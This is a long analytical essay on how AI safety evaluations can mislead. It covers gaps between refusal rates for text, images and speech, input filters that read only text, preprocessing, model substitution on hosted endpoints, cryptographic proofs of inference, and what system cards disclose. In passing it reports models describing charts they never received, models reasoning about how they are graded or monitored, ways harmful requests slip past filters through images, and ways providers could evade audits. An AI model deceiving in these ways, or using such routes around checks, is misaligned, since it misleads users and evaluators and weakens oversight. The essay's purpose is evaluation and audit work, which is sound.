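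Wang and colleagues, who used mostly synthetic voices, found that models refused explicitly harmful requests at nearly the same rate in speech as in text. In English, Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often (92.1%) than written ones (82.5%). But it leaked secrets such as account numbers and passwords in 77.7% of tests with clear speech, compared with 23.9% of text tests. The five open model variants leaked slightly less in speech than in text. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction for speech to every model and every risk.

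Most of these studies used open models far smaller than the leading commercial products, so the gaps may differ in size in those products. But larger models can have the problem too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most of the eight models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave standard refusals more often to text-only prompts than to prompts with images.

### A filter that reads only text

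The gap can be wider in a complete product, because its filters may not check every type of input the model accepts. Suppose a chat app's model accepts both text and pictures, but its input filter checks only typed text. An evaluator types 1,000 harmful requests. The model would comply with 200 of them, but the filter blocks 95% of those, so the evaluator gets 10 harmful answers and reports a safety score of 99%.

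If the same requests arrive as pictures, the filter has no harmful text to read. A model as cautious with pictures as with text would give 200 harmful answers, for a score of 80%. If it complied with 40% of the pictures, the score would be 60%. Evaluators can't tell from the 99% which of these is true, because the test didn't measure how the filter or the model handles images.

An output filter would help, because the answer is text even when the request is an image or audio. If the filter caught 90% of harmful answers, the 400 in the worse case would fall to 40. It might catch fewer when an answer makes sense only alongside the picture, such as one that refers to "the second item" without naming it.

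A developer can screen speech by running a text filter on a transcript, but transcription errors then carry over into the filter's results. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that two versions of Whisper made noticeably more word errors on speech about self-harm than on most other unsafe content. A filter that relied on those transcripts could be least reliable for users in crisis.

Other filters read the original input. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one that covers text, images, video and audio, and reports that training on some kinds of input helped it with others. But a version trained without text did worse on spoken requests, so evaluators still need results for each kind of input. Zhang and colleagues showed that a blank picture can make some models refuse less, yet it contains nothing for even a good image filter to flag.

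### What reaches the model

Products usually alter pictures, video and sound before the model receives them, which is called preprocessing. Li and colleagues, for example, scaled every image so that its longer side was 1,024 pixels. This would shrink a photograph 4,096 pixels wide to a quarter of its width, and lettering 20 pixels high to 5 pixels, which is probably too small to read. If a user photographs a chemical's label, the model might be able to read the product name but not the smaller hazard warning.

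Video systems often keep only some frames. If a system takes one frame every ten seconds, a two-second scene has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in one. A tester who put the harmful part of a video in that scene would usually be testing the model on a harmless video.

When preprocessing removes the harmful part of a request, the model can look safe by accident. Savoldi and colleagues scored these cases separately. GPT-realtime-2 gave harmful answers in only 1.1% of tests and borderline ones in 3.2%, so counting all other answers as safe would give a rate of 95.7%. But in 9.9% of tests, the answer was harmless because the model had misunderstood the input, which leaves about 86% in which it understood the request and responded safely. Misunderstandings were more common with non-native speakers of English.

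Pan and colleagues dealt with this by asking each model separately to describe what it had received. They then calculated

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / understood inputs.

Suppose a model understands 50 of 100 harmful pictures and gives harmful answers to 20 of those 50. Its ordinary attack success rate is 20%, but its rate conditional on understanding the picture is 40%. The ordinary rate describes the current product, while the conditional rate better indicates what might happen if the developer improved the encoder or an attacker sent clearer pictures.

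Testers can also introduce errors by cleaning their data. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic recordings in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but at most 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. The filter made the comparison between text and speech fairer, but it also removed some of the recordings that a product using transcription would be most likely to get wrong.

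### When the image never arrives

Sometimes the model receives no image, perhaps because an upload failed or the interface did not support the file, and its answer may not reveal this. For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often models answered deceptively, for instance by describing a chart they had not received. The older o3 answered deceptively in 87% of cases, and GPT-5's reasoning model in 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

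If images failed to reach o3, a tester could have collected hundreds of confident answers without noticing. In a capability test, the wrong answers would make the model look poor at reading charts. In a safety test with the harmful request inside the image, harmless answers about an imagined picture would count as passes. A tester using GPT-5 would have noticed the fault much sooner, but if the model gave such answers 9% of the time, 1,000 missing images would still produce about 90 misleading answers.

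If the model truthfully replies that it can't see an image, an automated judge may record a refusal and wrongly credit the model with caution. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) avoids this by counting refusals due to missing visual evidence separately from other refusals. Testers can also include a few harmless images with known contents and check that the model describes them correctly.

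### What evaluators need to ask for

The developer should say whether the model receives images and sound through an encoder or as text, and whether this differs between products. A voice app might use transcripts while the API sends recordings directly to the model. A score from one would then be weak evidence about the other.

Evaluators should also ask which encoder the product uses and whether it is publicly available. They can't infer the encoder from the language model's name. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) covers audio models that share a language model but use different versions of Whisper and different connecting layers. If the encoder is public, attackers can study it on their own computers without sending requests that the developer could detect, so a test limited to a few hundred attempts through the product may underestimate a skilled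 attacker. The developer may have good reason to tell evaluators the encoder's name in confidence.

Evaluators need to know whether each filter reads the original image or recording, a transcript or description of it, or only the typed text. They also need the preprocessing settings, including the maximum image size, the rate at which the system samples video frames and the version of any transcription software. Ideally, the developer would let them see the processed input, which would also show whether an image had arrived.

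Evaluators need separate safety scores for text, images and speech, measured on the same requests. Savoldi and colleagues found documented safety evaluations for only 14 of 38 speech models, and the developers of three of those 14 did not specify which languages they had tested. Where a developer has no matched scores, evaluators can send the same requests of their own as text, images and speech. They can also add a blank image or a silent recording to some of the typed requests to see whether the attachment alone changes the answers.

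## Is the tested system the same one that people use?

Customers can rely on a safety score only if the system they use is the one the evaluator tested. This is easy to check for ordinary software. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a security finding usually refers to a version number or a hash, which is a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. A name such as GPT-4o refers to whatever configuration the company is running at the time, so the system behind it may have changed since the test.

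### How the two come apart

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and testers who must finish before a release may have to test an early one. They may also receive a helpful-only version, or use a different reasoning setting than most customers do.

After release, a company can save money by storing each of the model's weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16, so the quantized model calculates slightly different answers. When a developer releases weights openly, other companies can host the model, and each chooses its own quantization, randomness settings and default system prompt.

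Hosts rarely announce these choices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses where customers' software sends requests) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. One host, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. Openly released models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, although this may partly reflect which endpoints the researchers chose.

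The other parts of a system change too. OpenAI retrained GPT-5's router continually, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times between its launch in June 2026 and the end of August.

### Three documented stand-ins

In April 2025, Meta entered a variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had tuned the variant for conversation, and it differed from the model Meta released for download. Meta's announcement called the entry an experimental chat version, but both models were called Llama 4 Maverick. When the ranking's operators added the released model, it placed far lower. The original votes were valid evidence about the variant, but a business could learn very little from them about the model it could download. A developer could do the same in a safety ranking by entering a more cautious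 variant than the one it releases.

The early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave its biological weapons experts was also a stand-in for the final model. Anthropic used the same version in three automated tests on known weapons, which covered long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and attempts to get past DNA screening. Without comparing the two directly, Anthropic expected the early version's relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar" to the final model's.

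This expectation is plausible but untested, and later training could have raised or lowered the model's skills. For known weapons, an underestimate would probably not have changed the decision, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help and applies the matching protections. Testing an earlier version matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Some of the evidence came from the final model, including automated design tests and an exercise with biologists, but the trial in which teams tried to plan a catastrophic attack used the earlier version.

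OpenAI made a similar choice for gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which gpt-5-thinking spends extra computation on parallel lines of work. OpenAI judged the ordinary model's safety results to be "strong proxies" and did not rerun the tests. The weights are the same, so the refusal training is too. But the safety of the final answer also depends on how the setting combines the parallel attempts. Suppose it produces eight independent answers, each with a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If it picks the most detailed one, and harmful answers are always more detailed than refusals, the harm rate rises to

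1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸ = 3.9%.

If it follows the majority, the rate falls almost to zero. An evaluator could check which rate applies with only 300 jailbreak prompts, and should expect one or two harmful answers at the lower rate and about twelve at the higher one.

### When a stand-in is good enough

Testing a model that differs from the product can still give a useful bound on the product's capabilities. If a helpful-only model fails a dangerous task despite thorough elicitation, that is fairly good evidence that a version with more refusals would fail too, provided that later training added no relevant skill. However, a helpful-only model's compliance rate does not show how often the released model refuses, and low capability at a modest reasoning setting does not rule out high capability at a stronger one.

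Better evidence comes from running both versions on a shared set of tasks. Suppose only the deployed version completes a of n tasks, and only the stand-in completes b. The estimated difference in their success rates, and its standard error, are

Δ = (a − b)/n and SE ≈ √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

Suppose the evaluator runs 200 tasks and the stand-in completes 60% of them. Only the deployed version completes 14 of the tasks, and only the stand-in completes another 6, so Δ is 4 points with a standard error of 2.2 points. The deployed version's true success rate could plausibly be 8 points higher than the stand-in's, or 68%. That would support a claim that the product is below a danger threshold of 75%, but not a claim that it is below a threshold of 65%.

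The shared tasks have to test the skill in question. Anthropic could have run the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 on the automated design tests it gave the final model, which tend not to trigger refusals. The comparison would have shown any general gain or loss in biological skill, although those tests measure skill at novel design more than knowledge of existing pathogens.

### Comparing samples of text

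Outsiders who suspect a difference can compare the answers from two endpoints statistically. The standard formulation comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor draws prompts x from a chosen set and collects answers y from a trusted reference copy, which produces them with probabilities P(y|x), and from the endpoint under suspicion, which produces them with probabilities Q(y|x). The hypotheses are

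H₀: P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt in the set,
H₁: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) for at least one of them.

The best-performing test in the study counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. It then calculates

D = (average match within P) + (average match within Q) − 2 × (average match between P and Q).

If two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 9, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources are identical, D should be close to zero. To judge whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often D is at least that large.

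A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made), with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It almost always detected from the text alone that one model had been swapped for another, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

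Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as legitimate and used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Some hosted versions differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would have.

A flag does not mean that the endpoint is less safe. On coding tasks, the statistical distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The study's prompts were Wikipedia passages, programming problems and general instructions, so a safety evaluator would need to add harmful and borderline requests to detect a change in refusals. A pass is also weak evidence, because a test with 77% power misses a real change almost a quarter of the time.

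### Honest variation and partial substitution

Two honest hosts running the same weights may produce different text because they use different randomness settings or repetition penalties. A dishonest host may use a cheaper model for only some of the answers. If the real model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests and the cheaper model to 20%, using the cheaper model for a tenth of the answers raises the rate to 2.9%.

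TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this situation. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had produced it. Legitimate settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that remain very surprising. The alarm threshold allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

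The table shows how often the test detected a substitute using 200 requests, or 400 in the last column. "Short" means answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and "ordinary" means longer answers with the host's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
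| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A substitute model from another company is easy to detect, but an older model from the same family can go unnoticed. The older Qwen model almost completely escaped detection when the answers came from its developer's own platform, so how a host runs a substitute can affect detection as much as the choice of model.

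With the same allowance for honest variation, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect 10% substitution. Their 77.4% figure is consistent with this because it applies to endpoints where every answer came from the altered model and the settings were known.

### Closed models

*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude or GPT-6. They can only compare an endpoint's answers with earlier answers from the same endpoint. This can reveal a change, but not which model the endpoint originally served. An evaluator therefore needs to save reference answers from the endpoint on the day of the safety test.

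Newer methods make repeated checks cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which two possible next tokens are nearly tied, because a tiny change to the model can alter which one it picks. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best test that uses only text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint and accumulates evidence over time, so an auditor can stop once the evidence is strong enough.

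Developers sometimes supply data to identify a system. OpenAI's API, for example, can return a "system fingerprint", a code that is meant to change with the configuration behind an endpoint. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months from six model names. They found that the codes weren't stable enough to identify a configuration for any of the names, even those that specify a dated snapshot. This doesn't show that the models' safety kept changing, because a changed code may reflect a harmless server update.

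Text comparisons can also miss changes that matter for safety. If a developer retrains its biology filter, answers about history or cooking will look the same. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a developer could tune a new configuration to match the old one on the prompts it expects auditors to send. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their prompts private and including requests that come close to triggering the filters.

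### Proving which model answered

Another approach uses cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and later prove that the model produced a particular response. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. After a response, a program called the prover generates a proof that the response was computed from those weights. The customer or evaluator then uses a separate program, the verifier, to check the proof against the commitment. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing else about the weights.

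An evaluator could record the commitment during a safety test, and a customer could later check that a proof refers to the same commitment. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says such proofs could show whether third-party results still apply to the model in service. Such proofs would also have exposed the mismatch between Meta's ranking entry and its released model, because different weights produce different commitments.

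The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving a response took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving every answer would be far too expensive for most products, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the computing bill.

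Spot checks could still catch a dishonest provider. If the provider replaces a tenth of its answers and an auditor demands proofs for 30 past answers chosen at random, the auditor has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one replacement, assuming the provider cannot prove a replaced answer and honest answers always pass.

The second assumption is doubtful for now. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial systems use faster, less exact arithmetic. Their outputs can differ in long answers or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider could not then produce a proof. FlashProve's test model was Llama 4 Maverick, and according to *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing proof system, the weights came from a third party's 4-bit release. A proof made with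 those weights would identify the compressed copy rather than Meta's original.

Song's alternative checks random samples of the calculation that the provider ran and allows for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues this is strict enough to catch common forms of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. A safety evaluator might want a stricter limit, since changing a few words can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

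Auditors with more access can use methods that need fewer resources. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's internal activity into a short code that can reveal unauthorised changes. Song notes that checking this kind of code requires the weights and the full text the model received, which an evaluator of a closed model normally lacks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) favours secure hardware that can verify what software it is running, though this requires trusting the chip maker.

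### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof covers only the calculation the provider committed to. Product B, from the earlier example, combines a permissive model with good filters. If its developer switches the filters off after the safety test, the harm rate rises from 1% to 50%, but every answer still comes with a valid proof that the tested model produced it.

The commitment in Song's design covers hidden system prompts but not external classifiers, summaries of the model's reasoning or the truth of tool outputs. A developer could commit to a classifier as a separate model, but the evaluator would also need proof that the classifier had checked each request and that the product had acted on its output.

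Proofs and text comparisons therefore help check different parts of the system. A proof can establish which weights produced a response, even when the substituted weights are very similar to the originals. Comparing responses to a fixed set of borderline requests over time can reveal that a filter has changed, even if the tester never sees the filter. Neither method shows that the original weights were safe.

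### When a result expires

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if a later reader can use the system's identifier to find the configuration the evaluator tested, and "unbound" if not. An unbound claim may still be true of some past configuration, but a customer can't tell whether it applies to the product they are using. To bind a safety result, the developer has to give the evaluator an exact snapshot identifier, preferably a hash or commitment, along with the compression and reasoning settings. Each filter, system prompt and router also needs a version identifier.

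The developer also needs to keep a log of changes to every part. Each entry would give the date, the part changed, the affected surfaces and whether the developer reran any safety tests. A changelog like the one in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 can't replace this log because it tracks edits to the document. It lists the June 11 change to the AI research safeguard among spelling corrections and fixes to figures. For models that other companies host, each host would have to keep its own log.

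With such a log, an evaluator can set expiry rules in advance. A change to one part need not cancel every result:

| Change | Capability result | Model's own refusal rate | Strength of the product's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Expires | Expires | Expires |
| Compressed weights or a new host | Recheck | Recheck | Expires if the filters differ |
| Stronger reasoning setting or harness | Expires as an upper limit | Recheck | Recheck |
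| New system prompt | Usually stands | Recheck on that surface | Recheck on that surface |
| Retrained filter or router | Stands if the test bypassed it | Stands if the test bypassed it | Expires |

A recheck can be much smaller than the original test. The evaluator can rerun a shared set of tasks, calculate the largest plausible difference as above, and extend the original result to the system people use if the conclusion would still hold with a difference that large.

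Results also need a time limit, because change logs can be incomplete. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reported 37 suspected changes, or at most about 0.6 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have roughly a one-in-four chance of changing within six months. This is only a rough guide, because some endpoints changed repeatedly and the method was not designed to track filters. If a product's safeguards change as often as Fable 5's did in its first summer, a safeguard result without a change log would be doubtful after a few weeks.

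## How much do model cards and system cards reveal about a system's parts?

Model cards and system cards are public documents in which a developer describes a new model and reports the tests it ran. People usually check them first to find out which snapshot, filters and prompt produced a published safety score.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a page or two of documentation for every trained model. Developers would state what the model is for, how they tested it, and how its accuracy differs between groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Such a program takes in a picture and returns a label, so a description of the model covers most of what a user encounters. System cards came later, for products with more parts. Meta published one in 2022 about how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's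 feed, and OpenAI used the term in 2023 for its report on the risks of GPT-4.

Readers can no longer rely on the names "model card" and "system card" to know what a document covers. OpenAI calls its document on GPT-6 Astra a system card, but many of the safety scores in it come from testing the model with the system's other safeguards switched off.

### Two names for one model

Anthropic uses product names to show which configuration a score belongs to. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's November launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A "Mythos" score therefore comes from the model with fewer filters, while a "Fable" score comes from the public product and includes any answers from a substitute model. paddo notes that Anthropic first put both configurations in one benchmark table with the September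 release of version 5.1.

A wrong label changes what a result means. Two days after the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the system card. Until then, readers would have taken those figures as measurements of Mythos, the less restricted product. Anthropic also corrected the reasoning effort listed for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Anyone who quoted the earlier version can use the card's public change log to find and fix the mistake.

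Anthropic doesn't always distinguish between the two names. In the summary of the 5.1 card, it says that both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. That is true of the weights they share, but not of the product available to Fable 5.1's users.

Two names also can't distinguish every configuration. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. If each programme lifts only the filters for its own field, as Anthropic once planned for biologists, "Mythos" refers to at least two configurations. Version 5.2 also has an optional fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Before applying safety scores from ordinary mode to fast mode, a customer would need to know whether fast mode changes the model's calculations or only the hardware that runs them.

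The effect of the harness can be harder to determine. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newest card's account of an exercise in which 32 participants used Mythos 5.2 on research problems about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic adds that teams had significant operational problems, which may have come from "specific product surfaces and tool use" rather than from the model's abilities.

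The low feasibility scores could therefore partly reflect faulty tools. To judge whether better software would have raised the scores, a reader would need to know which surface each team used and what went wrong. This matters because Anthropic uses such exercises to help decide whether a model has reached its higher danger threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached it, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed the decision.

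### Astra with and without its safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the safeguards in place differed between groups of tests. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests and its tests of difficult requests drawn from real use on the model without system-level safeguards. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. For some conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

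These details probably show whether classifiers were running in the cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI reported when it announced Astra's safeguards. If the refusal rates from those tests come from the card's fixed set of jailbreaks, the classifiers were off and the model produced the refusals without them.

OpenAI also gives a reason not to take Astra's 32-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at face value. It had AI attackers write the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

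### The parts compared

The table compares how Anthropic and OpenAI disclose seven facts about their systems. Anthropic's column draws on its documents for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For the encoders, it relies on *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that lists the architecture of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI's column covers only the sections of the GPT-6 Astra card on harmful requests, images and jailbreaks, so "absent" there means absent from those sections.

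"Per result" means a reader can match the fact to a particular score or group of scores. "In general" means the developer describes the fact without tying it to scores.

| Fact | Anthropic's Fable documents | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the name | Per result for some tests, otherwise in general. Anthropic calls Fable and Mythos "the same underlying model" | Per result. OpenAI attacked "the main model directly" in its jailbreak tests |
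| Routing rule | In general. Anthropic describes "a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model" | Absent |
| Filters on during each test | Per result for many tests. Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on mislabelled figures | Per group of tests. Jailbreak tests ran "without the safeguards we use in production" |
| System prompt | In general. Anthropic reports using the claude.ai prompt to address self-harm regressions | Absent |
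| Harness and tools | In general. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic on problems with "specific product surfaces and tool use" | In general. Some tests used chats connected to OpenAI's "Plugin services" |
| Encoders | Absent. *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture as "undisclosed" | Absent. Image tests "combine text and images" |
| Snapshot | Per result for some tests. Anthropic expected an early version's biology skills to be "broadly similar" | In general. Older models' scores "may reflect later versions of those models" |

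Both developers describe filters better than most other parts, and neither describes the encoders. Astra generally handled harmful requests that combined text and images better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Stronger refusal training could explain the difference, but so could an encoder that reads images more accurately and lets the model recognise more harmful ones. A business that plans to send Astra blurry photographs or scanned forms would want to know which explanation is right.

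The missing snapshots make scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and test data also change between cards. If Sol's card and Astra's card give different scores for Sol, a reader can't tell whether the model changed or only the test.

### A regression hidden by the filters

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. The distinction matters for safety because OpenAI judged that Astra, but not Sol, had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

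*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI reports adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Refusal scores from before and after that adjustment describe different systems, even if the scores appear under the same model name.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates how large such a difference can be. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access three weeks before release and tested variants of Astra with different safeguards. In one test, an agent must get dangerous DNA sequences past the checks that suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request. The first variant tested with the biology classifiers off refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused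 every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers still off.

A card with only the production result would have shown 100% both before and after the fix. The regression would still have mattered to customers with permission to bypass the classifiers, and to anyone who found a jailbreak that defeated them. Customers would also want to know whether OpenAI made the fix in the weights or only in a system prompt.

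SecureBio is equally clear about what its capability scores leave out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with the classifiers off. SecureBio calculates this score as

correct answers / (all questions − refused questions).

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its corrected score is 60%, but a user would have got only 36 correct answers to the 100 questions. SecureBio says its scores describe the questions the model answered, not the help available through the public product. It also includes a review of its methods against AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent assessments.

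### OpenAI's reporting list, applied to OpenAI

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI recommended that reports give six kinds of detail, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- the content of the tasks
- the tested system, meaning the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including turns, retries, time and cost
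- the methods used to draw out the result
- checks for problems that could distort the score, such as refusals, leaked answers or signs that the model suspected a test

OpenAI wrote the list for third parties, but developers know at least as much about their own tests, so their cards should meet the same standard.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card does well at explaining what its biology tests are used to show and what they contain. It separates the tests OpenAI used to assess its High and Critical biology thresholds from those it ran for information only. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI says the test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and calls it exploratory. These details are enough for a reader to see that small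 differences in score mean little.

The checks for distorted results are also fairly thorough. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised that section to separate cases where the model only thought about grading from cases where it acted on those thoughts and undermined the result. Later in September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor and lists this among the card's main findings.

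On budgets, OpenAI's reporting is uneven. For jailbreaks spread over several turns, it shows how often Astra withstands every one of n attacks, for different values of n. This is a good match for its own list, because an attacker with more tries is more likely to succeed. For hidden instructions in outside material, it reports an average over individual attempts, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would still succeed at least once with probability

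1 − 0.9979²⁰⁰ ≈ 34%.

Real attempts on one target are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a reader who saw only the 99.79% could easily overestimate the protection against a persistent attacker.

The largest gap is in the description of the tested system. OpenAI states which safeguards were on, but the Astra card's sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks don't give the reasoning setting. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave its general rule, which is to test safety at the lowest reasoning setting in each product, because most use happens there, and capability at the highest, to find an upper limit.

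Each half of that rule is sensible, but together they mean that the refusal scores and the capability scores come from different configurations. Neither set of scores shows how reliably a model refuses at maximum effort, the setting a serious attacker would probably choose. OpenAI could provide this information by repeating its jailbreak tests at maximum effort or by citing evidence that effort doesn't affect refusals.

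### Surveys across the industry

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose. The average was 40 points, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't measure a change in company behaviour alone. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek (a Chinese developer of open-weight models) 32, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

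These scores predate all the 2026 cards. They are also only loose evidence of what a card discloses about a system's parts, because many of the indicators concern training data, computing power and effects on society. A company could gain dozens of points by describing its data without stating which filters were on during a safety test.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant here because it covers products that act through tools. The researchers collected 45 kinds of information on each of 30 agents from public sources and correspondence with developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. Many agents run on another company's model, so a careful customer may find a detailed card for the model but nothing about the agent's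 harness or permissions.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts and provide a three-page template. They ask developers to report which version of the model was tested, which safety measures were active, how its best performance was drawn out, how human experts did on the same tasks, and how the result affected the company's decision. Most of these requirements would suit a hacking or jailbreak test equally well.

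### How long should a card be?

Google aims to keep its model cards short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information" about limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The company had already expanded the cards somewhat with its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), in which it promised more of this information than earlier cards had contained.

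Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping cards short. Few customers will read a long technical report, and important facts can get lost in one. For example, Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on AI research on page 13 of the Fable 5 card. The biology tests alone take up pages 7 to 22 of the GPT-6.2 card, according to Turner. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, concentrates on what is new. Longer cards also take more work to prepare, and details about safeguards may help people get around them.

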